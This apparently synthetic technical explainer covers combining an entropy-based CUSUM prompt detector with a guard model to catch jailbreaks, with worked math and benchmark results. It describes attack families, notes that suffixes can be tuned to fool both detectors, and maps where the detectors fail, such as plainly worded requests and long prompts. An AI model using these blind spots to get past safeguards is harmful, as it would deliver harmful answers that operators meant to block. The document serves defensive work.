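# Combining an entropy-based prompt detector with a guard model: when to call the guard, what to do with flagged prompts, and what to do when the two disagree

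## What the entropy detector and the guard model each measure

An entropy-based prompt detector measures how uncertain a language model's predictions are while the model processes a user's prompt, and flags the prompt when that uncertainty rises and stays high. A guard model is a second language model used only to label a prompt or an answer as safe or unsafe. Operators use both to keep people from getting harmful answers from the first model. The detector needs almost no extra computation, so it can run on every prompt, but it doesn't take the meaning of the text into account. The guard does, but each check requires an extra model call, so operators may run it only on some prompts.

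### Entropy and perplexity

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write an answer, the software uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it and repeats. The model can also compute these probabilities for text it didn't write, including the user's prompt and the system prompt, which is a fixed set of instructions that the operator places before every user message.

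Next-token entropy measures how spread out the prediction is at one position:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{<t}) \, \log p(v \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $v$ runs over the vocabulary and $x_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$. With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats. Suppose the model gives nonzero probability to only three tokens at each position. If it gives "Paris" 0.90 and "located" and "a" 0.05 each after "The capital of France is", the entropy is 0.39 nats. If it gives "film" 0.4, "song" 0.3 and "colour" 0.3 after "My favourite", the entropy is 1.09 nats, just under the three-token maximum of ln 3, or 1.10. The maximum for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens is 10.4 nats.

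Perplexity is calculated from the probability *p* that the model assigned to each token that actually came next. The negative log-likelihood of that token is −ln *p*, which is 0.11 for "Paris" in the example and 3.00 for "located". Perplexity is the exponential of the mean of these values over a text. For three consecutive tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.05, the mean is 1.26 and the perplexity is 3.5.

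Entropy and perplexity are closely related. Entropy is the expected negative log-likelihood of the next token under the model's own probabilities, calculated before that token is seen. In practice, the two differ because perplexity summarizes a whole text in one number, while entropy gives a value at every position, which a detector can track through the prompt.

### Adversarial suffixes and why perplexity misses them

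A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give an answer its safety training should have prevented. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of defences, describes several families. Some attackers write the prompt by hand, and others have a language model write it. Others disguise the request by splitting it up or translating it into a language where safety training is weaker, or work towards it over several turns of conversation. Still others use a program to search for an adversarial suffix, which is text that, when added to the end of a request, makes the model answer what it would otherwise refuse.

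Early adversarial suffixes were gibberish, which has high perplexity, so a simple upper limit on perplexity caught them. Wang and colleagues point out that such filters work only against unreadable suffixes. Newer search methods look for text that both defeats the refusal and reads naturally.

*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) shows how badly this hurts a perplexity limit. It compares 1,012 suffix attacks from five attack families with 1,012 harmless prompts chosen to have the same spread of perplexities as the fluent attacks. On six open models, perplexity's AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, was between 0.46 and 0.51, no better than chance. Because the harmless prompts were chosen to match the fluent attacks, this result does not estimate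 how perplexity performs on ordinary traffic. It does mean that harmless prompts with such perplexities are easy to find, and that a limit strict enough to catch the attacks would catch those prompts too.

Scoring a prompt by its most surprising short stretch works much better than scoring it by its average. With the best window for each model, the AUROC was 0.77 to 0.91. But this method also depends on harmless text being predictable. In a separate test on LLaMA-2-7B, Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose harmless prompts with three times the perplexity of the fluent attacks. A 15-token window, set to the threshold that scored best by their measure, flagged 99% of these harmless prompts. Their entropy detector, CPD Online, flagged 18% of them and caught 84% of the attacks.

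They reason that an attacker searching for fluent text needs positions where many next tokens are plausible, because there the attacker can choose a token that serves the attack and keeps the text readable. Entropy is high at these positions, so a suffix tends to show up as a long stretch of raised entropy, even if no single token in it is surprising. CPD Online uses the system prompt's entropies as a baseline and keeps a running sum, the CUSUM, of the user prompt's deviations from it. The authors call entropy a heuristic proxy and don't claim that it guarantees optimal detection.

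### What a guard model takes in and puts out

A guard model takes in content and a policy. *SingGuard* (2026), which describes one such model, writes the task as

$$f_\theta(x, P) \rightarrow (y, z, c)$$

where $x$ is the content (the user's query, the assistant's answer or both, sometimes with an image) and $P$ is the list of rules in force. The output $y$ is the label, safe or unsafe; $z$ is an optional passage of reasoning; and $c$ is the category or rule that the content breaks. "Safe" thus has a narrow meaning: the content breaks none of the rules in $P$. A real danger that no rule covers may still come out as safe.

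Shieldstral, a 3-billion-parameter model that Mistral AI released in August, is one of several open guards current in late 2026. According to Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*, the operator writes the policy as a yes/no question, such as whether the content promotes physical violence. The software then converts the model's scores for the tokens "yes" and "no" into a number between 0 and 1. The verdict is therefore a next-token probability, and the question determines what the token means. It takes a single forward pass, and the operator can choose the cut-off. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model matches or beats much larger guards with fixed categories, though these are the developer's own tests.

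A second recent guard, described in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), dates from June and has 4 billion parameters. It labels the prompt and the answer separately, lists the violated categories on request and, when the operator supplies a policy, gives brief reasoning before its verdict. Qwen3Guard is older, released in September (Qwen, 2025), but *PGuard* (2026) still uses it as a point of comparison. Its three labels are Safe, Controversial and Unsafe (*Qwen3Guard*, Mozilla documentation). Anyone who needs a yes or no must decide whether Controversial counts as safe or unsafe; *PGuard* counts it as unsafe.

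Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, observe that most guards output only a label, without an explanation. The comparison of guards in *TRACE* (2026) shows this for Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard, and lists YuFeng-XGuard among the exceptions. Written reasoning uses extra tokens, and Islam and colleagues warn that it can sound plausible without reflecting how the guard reached its decision. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the company's reasoning guard for cases where labels that people can understand matter more than speed.

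Even a bare label requires a model call. Alshaalan and Rodrigues measured 0.55 seconds per prompt for the first version of Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, and 0.51 for the second, on one H100 graphics processor. Those guards date from 2023 and 2024. A small guard such as Shieldstral may well be faster, but the operator still has to host and run it. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison made in partnership with NVIDIA, calls a guard "a tax on every request". The guard can often check the prompt while the main model runs, so the user doesn't notice the delay, but checking the answer may delay its delivery.

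The entropy detector needs much less extra computation than a guard model because it reuses probabilities from the model it protects. It is a native guardrail in *PGuard*'s terms, while a guard model is an external one. An operator who rents a model through an interface that returns only text can't use the detector, because the interface doesn't provide those probabilities.

### Four kinds of prompt

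The entropy detector checks whether text is statistically odd, and the guard model checks whether it is harmful. Text can have either property without the other, so prompts fall roughly into four kinds.

| Kind of prompt | Invented example | Entropy detector | Guard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and harmless | "How do I keep fresh basil from wilting?" | No alarm | Safe |
| Odd but harmless | "What does this mean? 14:02:11 WARN pool-7 conn=0x3fa retry 4/5 ETIMEDOUT" | May raise an alarm | Safe |
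| Plainly worded but harmful | "Write a message that tricks my grandmother into sending me her bank password." | No alarm | Unsafe |
| Harmful with an adversarial suffix | The same request, followed by a paragraph of machine-made text | Usually an alarm | Often unsafe, but the suffix may mislead the guard |

The table gives the expected results, and both detectors depart from them.

The entropy detector is poor at catching plainly worded harmful requests. Alshaalan and Rodrigues found that user requests, normal or malicious, have entropies much like those of the system prompt. The grandmother example contains no unusual text for the detector to pick up. The detector probably misses many handwritten jailbreaks too, since they are in ordinary prose. Only the guard can catch these prompts, and it misses a good number. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, a test on harmful content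 from four datasets, the best guard missed 16% and some missed up to 75%. Larger guards did no better than smaller ones.

Logs, code and text in rare languages can trigger false alarms from the entropy detector. Alshaalan and Rodrigues warn that harmless prompts unlike the calibration text could set off needless interventions, and they advise operators to audit false alarms by language and subject. Their 18% figure omits part of this problem because they excluded Swahili and Finnish prompts from that test, to avoid extreme effects from how tokenizers split those languages. A guard should pass harmless text such as a server log because it breaks no rule, but it will not always do so. NVIDIA ran its guard on three collections of image-based questions that it assumed were entirely harmless, and the guard flagged between 0.1% and 6% of them.

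When a prompt contains an adversarial suffix, the guard can still classify the harmful request, and the entropy detector can pick up the shift in entropy that the suffix causes. Attackers can try to evade either detector. The benchmark includes suffixes tuned against both Llama Guard and the main model, and the benchmark paper concedes that an attacker might also search for suffixes that shift entropy less. Fooling both detectors at once should be harder than fooling one, but this is inferred from how differently they work, and an attacker who knows about both can try.

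Oddness and harm are also harder to separate than the table suggests. According to *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), Qwen3Guard has a category for jailbreaks, so it can flag the form of an attack as well as its subject. A harmful request in a rare language is also odd, even without a suffix.

### Counting the errors

Four rates describe how often a detector errs. The counts below are for the first version of Llama Guard on a stream of 17,297 prompts that Alshaalan and Rodrigues assembled to resemble mostly harmless traffic. They report the totals, but the four inner cells are calculated from their rounded precision and recall and may be off by several prompts.

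| | Guard flags it | Guard passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 615 | 109 | 724 |
| Harmless | 184 | 16,389 | 16,573 |
| Total | 799 | 16,498 | 17,297 |

- Recall is the share of attacks caught: 615 of 724, or 85%.
- Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are attacks: 615 of 799, or 77%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts flagged: 184 of 16,573, or 1.1%.
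- The base rate is the share of attacks among all prompts: 724 of 17,297, or 4.2%.

The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.81. It does not count the 16,389 harmless prompts that the guard correctly passed. The likelihood ratio, which is recall divided by the false positive rate, is roughly 77, so the guard gives an "unsafe" verdict about 77 times as often on an attack as on a harmless prompt.

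Precision can mislead because it depends on the base rate of attacks as well as on the detector. Suppose attacks made up only 0.1% of traffic and the guard's recall and false positive rate stayed the same. Out of 100,000 prompts, 100 would be attacks, and the guard would catch 85 of them. It would also flag about 1,100 harmless prompts, so precision would fall from 77% to 7%.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose 4.2% because toxic and unsafe inputs make up 3% to 10% of prompts in large deployment logs. Those inputs include every sort of abuse, and prompts with machine-made suffixes are presumably a small part of them. A service that sees few such prompts should expect far lower precision than the results above show from any detector that looks only for suffixes.

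### The proposal to combine the two

Alshaalan and Rodrigues of University College London presented the entropy detector at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. In the same paper, they proposed using it as a gate for the guard. CPD Online scores every prompt, and the system calls the guard only if the score reaches a threshold and treats all other prompts as harmless. On the stream in the table above, the gate avoided a fair share of the guard calls at about the same F1.

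However, all 724 attacks in that stream carried a suffix, so the test provides no evidence about plainly worded harmful requests. If the entropies of those requests resemble those of harmless prompts, they will bypass the guard about as often as harmless prompts do, and the guard was the only detector that could have caught them.

The paper describes the combination as a sketch and says that anyone building it would have to decide when and how to intervene once a prompt is under suspicion, how to explain an alarm to a user who may only have pasted in a server log, and what to do when the detectors disagree. As an example, it offers a rule that flags a prompt only if the entropy detector raises an alarm and the guard also labels the prompt unsafe. That rule would not flag the request about the grandmother's bank password.

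## Computing the entropy alarm

CPD Online adds up how far a prompt's entropies rise above a baseline and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. CPD stands for change-point detection, the branch of statistics for finding when a series of measurements starts to behave differently. This running-sum method is a CUSUM test, which E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial inspection, to detect when a machine had drifted out of adjustment.

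### The baseline and the running sum

To set the baseline, the operator runs the model over the system prompt once, records the entropy at each token and takes the median, $\hat\mu_0$, as the normal level. The normal spread, $\hat\sigma_0$, comes from the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the entropies from their own median:

$$\hat\mu_0 = \text{median}(H_i^{\text{sys}}), \qquad \hat\sigma_0 = 1.4826 \cdot \text{median}\left(|H_i^{\text{sys}} - \hat\mu_0|\right)$$

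The factor 1.4826 makes $\hat\sigma_0$ equal to the standard deviation when the values follow a normal distribution. Suppose a system prompt had five tokens, with entropies of 0.30, 0.66, 1.20, 1.74 and 3.90. The median is 1.20. The distances from it are 0.90, 0.54, 0, 0.54 and 2.70, so the MAD is 0.54 and the scale is 0.80. The very uncertain token hardly affects the median or the scale, but it raises the mean to 1.56. Alshaalan and Rodrigues also set a small minimum for $\hat\sigma_0$, because the next step divides by it and a system prompt with nearly identical entropies would otherwise bring it close to zero.

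The detector then goes through the user's prompt one token at a time. It standardizes each entropy and adds the result to the running sum, which can't fall below zero:

$$Z_t = \frac{H_t - \hat\mu_0}{\hat\sigma_0}, \qquad W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + Z_t - k), \qquad W_0 = 0$$

The update subtracts the slack, $k$, from the sum at every token, and the main experiments use $k = 0$. The alarm goes off at the first token where $W_t$ reaches the alarm threshold, $W_t \geq h$. A single very uncertain token has little effect, because the ordinary tokens after it bring the sum back down. A long stretch of moderately raised entropy pushes the sum up steadily.

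When the alarm goes off, the detector also estimates where the suffix began. The estimate is the token after the last one where the sum was zero, or the first token of the prompt if the sum never returned to zero.

A prompt's overall score is the highest value that $W$ reaches. A gate for the guard would compare this score with its own threshold, set lower than the alarm's. The published pseudocode stops at the alarm and returns the maximum up to that point, so an operator who wants the whole prompt's maximum for logging or calibration has to let the loop run to the end.

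### A worked example

This example uses the baseline of 1.2 and the scale of 0.8 from above, with a threshold of $h = 6$. The prompt has four ordinary tokens followed by a five-token suffix.

| Token | Entropy | $Z$ | $W$ with $k = 0$ | $W$ with $k = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | −0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0 |
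| 5 (suffix starts) | 2.6 | 1.75 | 2.625 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 2.9 | 2.125 | 4.75 | 2.875 |
| 7 | 2.2 | 1.25 | 6.0, alarm | 3.625 |
| 8 | 3.1 | 2.375 | 8.375 | 5.5 |
| 9 | 2.7 | 1.875 | 10.25 | 6.875, alarm |

With $k = 0$, the alarm comes at token 7. The sum was last at zero at token 1, so the detector puts the onset at token 2, three tokens too early. The harmless spike at token 2 raised the sum to 1.5, and the next two tokens did not bring it back to zero.

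With $k = 0.5$, the sum is back at zero by token 3 and stays there at token 4. The detector now correctly places the onset at token 5, but it doesn't raise the alarm until token 9. In this example, slack improves the onset estimate but delays the alarm.

Real thresholds are much higher than 6. In their ICML presentation, Alshaalan and Rodrigues use 43.9 for plots of LLaMA-2-7B with $k = 0$. If a suffix's entropies average one scale unit above the baseline, the sum needs about 44 tokens to reach that threshold. In the plots, the sum rises steeply for GCG attacks, whose suffixes are usually gibberish, and more gradually for the fluent attacks.

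### Detection results

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested CPD Online on the same six models and the same prompts as the perplexity limit. The 1,012 attacks consist of 200 each from GCG, AutoDAN and AutoDAN-HGA, 312 from AdvPrompter and 100 from BEAST. Half of the 1,012 perplexity-matched harmless prompts come from TyDiQA, a multilingual set of questions, and half from OpenOrca, a collection of instructions.

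The table compares the entropy detector with windowed perplexity, which scores a prompt by its most surprising short stretch, here 1 to 20 tokens long. Each detector's threshold was tuned on four fifths of the data and tested on the remaining fifth, in rotation. The windowed perplexity results use the best window length for each model.

| Model | Windowed perplexity, F1 | CPD Online, $k = -0.5$ | CPD Online, $k = 0$ | CPD Online, $k = 0.5$ |
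|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

At $k = 0$, CPD Online had an F1 between 0.77 and 0.85, against 0.74 to 0.83 for windowed perplexity. Its lead was clearest on the two LLaMA models and disappeared on Vicuna-7B, where windowed perplexity also had the better AUROC, 0.85 to 0.82. A detector that flagged every prompt would get an F1 of 0.67 on an evenly split set, so these differences are a larger share of the useful range than they seem. But CPD Online's F1 varied a good deal between the five test portions, and on four of the six models its standard deviation was larger than its lead.

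F1 doesn't show how many harmless prompts the detector flags. On LLaMA-2-7B, at the threshold with the best F1, 79.55% of the flagged prompts were attacks. With an F1 of about 0.82, this implies a recall of about 85% and a false positive rate of about 22%, so the likelihood ratio is only about 4. The harmless prompts in this benchmark are deliberately difficult, so ordinary short questions may well cause fewer false alarms.

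An ablation on LLaMA-2-7B separates the effect of the running sum from that of entropy. Scoring a prompt by its single highest entropy gave an F1 of 0.699, and running the CUSUM over the same entropies gave 0.818. The same change raised the F1 for negative log-likelihood from 0.734 to 0.874. Most of the gain comes from adding up small deviations, and entropy is the weaker signal. Alshaalan and Rodrigues write that they keep entropy because, unlike negative log-likelihood, it allows a baseline from the system prompt. They don't explain why negative log-likelihood doesn't, and an operator could take the median and MAD of the system prompt's token likelihoods in the same way.

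CPD Online's lead over windowed perplexity also depends on tuning the threshold on the attack method being tested. Alshaalan and Rodrigues ran a further test in which they left one method out of a pool of three, four or five when tuning the threshold, then tested on that method. At $k = 0$, CPD Online's mean F1 for the three pool sizes was 0.49, 0.45 and 0.47, against 0.51, 0.47 and 0.48 for windowed perplexity. At $k = -0.5$, CPD Online regained a lead of about 0.02 to 0.03. The test somewhat favours windowed perplexity, because it uses whichever window turned out best for each model and omitted method.

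These scores are much lower than the earlier ones, partly because a single method supplies only 100 to 312 attacks, so false alarms count for more. With the recall and false positive rate estimated above, 200 attacks among 1,012 harmless prompts would give an F1 of 0.57 even if the method were familiar. The AUROC stayed near 0.9 in the runs with $k = -0.5$, so the detector's scores still ranked attacks above harmless prompts fairly well, but a threshold tuned on known attacks is less dependable. There is no good evidence that CPD Online at $k = 0$ beats windowed perplexity against a new attack method.

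### The problem with long prompts

Alshaalan and Rodrigues report no comparison between attacks and harmless prompts of the same length. This gap matters because a running sum has more chances to reach the threshold in a longer prompt. The following estimate of the effect of length is not from their paper.

Assume that the standardized entropies of a harmless prompt are independent, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With $k = 0$, $W$ is then a reflected random walk: it has no tendency to move up or down, but it can't go below zero. It wanders further from zero as the prompt gets longer, roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of tokens. Treating the walk as continuous, the probability that it reaches $h$ within $T$ tokens is

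$$P \approx 1 - \frac{4}{\pi} \sum_{j=0}^{\infty} \frac{(-1)^j}{2j+1} \exp\left(-\frac{(2j+1)^2 \pi^2 T}{8h^2}\right)$$

For $h = 40$, close to the threshold in the ICML presentation, this gives:

| Length of harmless prompt | Probability of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 100 tokens | under 0.1% |
| 400 tokens | 9% |
| 1,000 tokens | 41% |
| 2,000 tokens | 73% |
| 4,000 tokens | 94% |

A real walk moves in steps, so the true values are slightly lower. Using 43.9 instead of 40 changes the figures for 400 and 4,000 tokens to 6% and 90%. Either way, a threshold that works for short questions would flag almost every pasted report or long piece of code.

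Real entropies probably make the problem worse. Neighbouring tokens tend to have similar entropies, so the sum swings more widely than it would with independent values. Entropies are also skewed, because they can't fall below zero but can rise far above the median. In the five-token system prompt above, the median was 1.20 and the mean 1.56. User text with the same distribution would have an average $Z$ of 0.45, and the sum would climb to 40 in about 90 tokens without any attack. That example is extreme, but even an average $Z$ of 0.1 adds 40 to the sum over 400 tokens. An error in the baseline has the same effect, which is a reason to be wary of very short system prompts.

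The detector flagged about 22% of the harmless prompts in the benchmark, which gives some support to this worry. The published plots of the running sum extend to roughly 150 tokens, and the random walk would almost never reach 43.9 within that length. Either some of the harmless prompts were much longer than that, or their entropies drifted upwards more than they would in the random walk.

Part of the detector's success may also come from length. Every attack is a request with extra text on the end. If the attacks were longer on average than the harmless prompts, a score that grows with length would separate the two groups even without a change in entropy. Setting $k = -0.5$ raised F1 on all six models, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. This negative slack adds half a unit to the score at every token, whatever its entropy, so the score depends more on length. Scoring the same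 prompts by token count alone would show how much of the result length can explain.

The most direct fix is a positive slack. With $k = 0.5$ and the same assumptions, the sum tends to fall on harmless text instead of wandering. For normally distributed values and a threshold of 9, a standard approximation for CUSUM tests gives a false alarm rate of under 1% for 400 tokens and about 7% for 4,000, so the risk still grows with length, but slowly enough to manage.

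The slack has to be larger than the average $Z$ of harmless text and smaller than the average $Z$ of suffixes. In a CUSUM test it is usually set halfway between the two, so an operator should measure both averages instead of copying 0.5 from the paper. A poor choice of slack may explain why, in the table of results, CPD Online at $k = 0.5$ did worse than windowed perplexity on both Vicuna models. But these losses are hard to interpret if the benchmark rewards length, because it would then understate the value of slack.

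Another remedy is to set separate thresholds for different prompt lengths. The operator sorts harmless prompts into bands, for example up to 200 tokens, 200 to 1,000 and over 1,000, and sets each threshold so that the same share of prompts in each band exceeds it. This equalizes the false-alarm rate across bands but lowers recall. Under the random-walk assumptions with $k = 0$, keeping the false-alarm rate at 9% requires a threshold of 40 at 400 tokens and about 126 at 4,000. A suffix long enough to set off the alarm after a short question could then go unnoticed after a long document. Slack avoids most of this loss, so it makes sense to set the slack first and use length bands to correct any remaining differences in the false-alarm rate.

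### How accurate the onset estimate is

Alshaalan and Rodrigues report that 79.6% of CPD Online's triggers on LLaMA-2-7B fell inside the suffix, compared with 17% to 46% for windowed perplexity. These percentages describe where the alarm went off, which was token 7 in the worked example. They don't measure the accuracy of the onset estimate, which was token 2.

The other 20.4% of the triggers were false alarms on harmless prompts. None of the flagged attacks had an alarm before the suffix. The 79.6% therefore equals the precision at that threshold, and it would fall if attacks made up a smaller share of the prompts. The absence of early alarms is encouraging, but most of the harmful requests before the suffixes are single sentences, and the sum is unlikely to reach the required value of about 44 within one sentence.

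The paper gives no figures for how far the estimated onset is from the true one. The rough figures here come from the random-walk assumptions, not from the paper. With $k = 0$, the last zero before the suffix can lie almost anywhere in the ordinary text. For a 100-token request followed by a strong suffix, the estimated onset would be about 50 tokens too early on average, and it would fall within 10 tokens of the true onset only about one time in five. With $k = 0.5$ and normally distributed values, the average error shrinks to about 2 tokens. A few predictable words near the start of the suffix could still reset the sum and make the estimated onset too late.

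Alshaalan and Rodrigues call the last reset a "drift-onset marker", which is a fair description because it marks where the current rise began. With no slack, though, that rise may have begun well before the suffix. Anyone who wanted to cut out the suspected span would first need to measure how far the last reset is from the start of the suffix.

### Getting the probabilities out of the serving engine

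CPD Online needs the model's full next-token distribution at every position of the prompt. A serving engine, the software that runs a model for many users, already computes an internal state for each prompt token, but it normally converts only the last state into token probabilities because that is all it needs to start the answer. In LLaMA-2-7B, the conversion uses about 131 million of the model's 6.7 billion parameters, so converting every state adds roughly 2% to the computation for the prompt. The share is higher in small models with large vocabularies. Alshaalan and Rodrigues describe the overhead as negligible but don't report a timing for it.

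Moving all these probabilities out of the engine takes longer than computing them. At 4 bytes each, the 32,000 probabilities for one position take up 128 kilobytes, and those for a 1,000-token prompt take up 128 megabytes. The entropies would take up only 4 kilobytes. It is therefore better to compute the entropy on the graphics processor and return one number per token, which usually means modifying the engine.

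Without such a modification, the operator can use only what the engine's interface offers. vLLM, a widely used open-source engine, has separate settings for the log-probabilities of output tokens and prompt tokens. Setting the one for output tokens to −1 returns log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary. According to an apparently automated answer in the vLLM forum thread *How to obtain the logprob of a specified token in a step?*, the engine returns at most 20 log-probabilities per position unless the operator raises the limit, and the running time grows almost in proportion to the number returned. SGLang, another open-source engine, can return any number up to the size of the vocabulary. By default it covers only output tokens, so the operator has to specify the prompt position at which to start.

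Computing the entropy from only the 20 most likely tokens flattens the rises that the detector has to find. If the model assigns equal probability to 1,000 tokens, the entropy is 6.9 nats, but the top 20 contribute only 0.14 nats. The result is almost right only at positions where one token has nearly all the probability and the entropy is therefore low.

Reading out prompt probabilities can also disable prefix caching. With prefix caching, an engine stores its computations for text that many requests share, such as the system prompt, and reuses them. According to the current vLLM guide, a request for prompt log-probabilities ignores this cache and processes the full prompt again. For a system prompt of 2,000 tokens and a user message of 200, the engine processes 2,200 tokens instead of 200. In an earlier version of vLLM, operators had to turn prefix caching off entirely to get prompt log-probabilities.

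The algorithm doesn't require giving up caching. The system prompt's entropies need computing only once, and the engine has to process the user's new tokens anyway, so code inside the engine could calculate entropies for those tokens and leave the cache alone. On an unmodified engine, though, the lost caching may add more overhead than everything else the detector does, and an operator should include it when comparing the detector's overhead with that of a small guard.

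Negative log-likelihood would be easier to serve than entropy because it requires only the probability of the token that appears at each position, not probabilities for the whole vocabulary. It also scored higher in the ablation, so an operator has good reason to try it first. It doesn't solve the caching problem in vLLM, because it still relies on prompt log-probabilities.

The baseline and the user's prompt must go through the same calculation, whatever signal the operator uses. By default, vLLM returns raw values, computed before it applies temperature and other sampling settings. These are the right values to use. A higher temperature spreads the distribution out, so with processed values, a user's temperature setting could raise the entropy and set off an alarm.

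### Other ways to use entropy

CPD Online takes its entropies from the model's final layer as the model processes the prompt. Other detectors use earlier layers, the model's attention or the answer. They respond to different kinds of prompt, and most need more access to the model.

Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, use the model's own output matrix to convert the internal states of a middle layer into next-token probabilities (the logit lens). They measure whether the entropy of these probabilities tends to rise or fall through the prompt. One measure, monotonicity, is the share of steps from one token to the next in which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts. At about 69% of the model's depth, its mean AUROC was 0.94 on both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and 0.76 on Gemma-7b. Another measure, Kendall's τ, compares the order of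 the entropies with the order of the tokens. Its AUROC was 0.75 to 0.80 on all three models. In the final layer, it fell to 0.72 on Llama and 0.46 on Gemma but barely changed on Qwen3.

The harmful prompts in these tests are largely direct requests without machine-made suffixes, which CPD Online is likely to miss. A middle-layer detector would be a useful addition if it responded to harm, but it apparently doesn't. When Nikolenko and colleagues used harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, the mean AUROC for monotonicity dropped to between 0.35 and 0.44. This is below chance, so the harmless imitations tended to look more suspicious than the harmful prompts. The authors conclude that the signal reflects how a prompt is built rather than what the user requests. Entropy also falls through harmful prompts on Llama and Qwen3 but rises on Gemma, so an operator would have to establish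 the direction for each model and might have to check it again after fine-tuning.

Yigit, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Real-Time Jailbreak Detection via Safety-Weighted Semantic Entropy Probes*, use entropy to train a classifier. Semantic entropy measures how much a model's possible answers differ in meaning. Calculating it requires sampling several answers, grouping those that mean the same and computing the entropy over the groups, which would be slow to do for every prompt. They therefore train a small network, called a probe, to predict a safety-weighted version of the score from the model's internal states before it starts to answer. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with 9,697 harmful and 7,000 harmless prompts, the probe's AUROC was 0.989. CPD Online's results on its main benchmark are lower, but the two methods were tested on different prompts. The probe also needs training examples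 and access to internal states, whereas CPD Online needs harmless prompts and some known attacks only to set its thresholds.

Attention entropy instead measures how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier tokens. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracks it while the model writes its answer and uses it to adjust the model's internal computation. The baseline is the attention entropy over the last part of the user's prompt, so a prompt that naturally produces diffuse attention isn't treated as suspicious for that reason alone. *TERM* subtracts a small margin from the deviation from this baseline, scales the remainder and accumulates it as a weighted average that gives older values gradually less weight.

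Like CPD Online, this design uses a baseline and accumulation, and the ablation shows that both matter. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, the full method blocked 97% of attacks and refused 1.4% of harmless but sensitive requests. It refused 78% of those requests without the baseline and 83% without accumulation. Unlike a CUSUM with no slack, the fading average can't keep growing just because the text is long.

The results of Dang and colleagues are weaker evidence for attention entropy as a detector. Their layer-by-layer AUROC values approach 1.0, but the harmless prompts in that comparison are school mathematics problems, which differ from harmful requests in almost every way. The method ran at 94.3% of the undefended model's speed on one A100 graphics processor. A production engine might slow down more, since fast attention code often avoids storing the attention weights that the method needs.

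The most accessible signal is the model's uncertainty about its own answer. In *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026) have the model generate ten tokens and score its uncertainty about them, giving more weight to tokens that matter for the meaning. They call the score entropy, but it is a weighted negative log-likelihood. They reason that a well-trained model has low uncertainty both when it answers a normal question and when it gives its standard refusal, while a jailbreak should raise uncertainty by putting the model in an unfamiliar situation. The method needs only the probabilities of output tokens, so it can work through commercial APIs that return them.

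The attacks in this test disguise harmful requests with personas, inserted words and similar tricks instead of machine-made suffixes. With 50 prompts in each of three groups (harmless, openly harmful and jailbreak), the entropy method's F1 for detecting jailbreaks was 0.84 on Llama 3 8B and 0.78 on Mistral 7B. Llama Guard 3 1B, a small guard from Meta, scored 0.63 and 0.50. However, Rubenbauer and colleagues gave the guard only the first ten tokens of each answer, which may contain little to flag even when the answer is harmful. On Vicuna 13B, which has weak safety training, the guard did better, scoring 0.88 against 0.45 for the entropy method. Vicuna answered the jailbreaks about as confidently as it answered harmless questions.

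Their threshold is the 75th percentile of scores on harmless prompts, so it flags about a quarter of the harmless prompts used to set it. CPD Online's estimated rate on its difficult benchmark is similar, at 22%. Both rates are far too high for either method to block prompts without a second check.

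## Deciding when to call the guard

The gate calls the guard if a prompt's entropy score $s(x)$, the highest value of the running sum, reaches the gate threshold $\tau$. Otherwise, the system allows the prompt without calling the guard.

It is much worse for the gate to skip an attack than to send a harmless prompt to the guard. When it sends a harmless prompt, the operator pays for an extra call and the guard usually passes the prompt. When it skips an attack, only the main model's own refusal or a later check on the answer can still prevent harm. The gate threshold should therefore be low, but how low depends on the price of a guard call and on which attacks the operator needs the guard to catch.

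### The cost per prompt

The average cost of checking a prompt is

$$C = c_1 + e \, c_2$$

where $c_1$ is the cost of the first stage, $c_2$ is the cost of a guard call and $e$ is the escalation rate. The escalation rate depends on the base rate $b$, the share $r$ of attacks that the gate sends to the guard, and the share $f$ of harmless prompts that it sends:

$$e = b\,r + (1 - b)\,f$$

Attacks are rare, so $e$ is close to $f$. Nearly all the savings come from harmless prompts that skip the guard.

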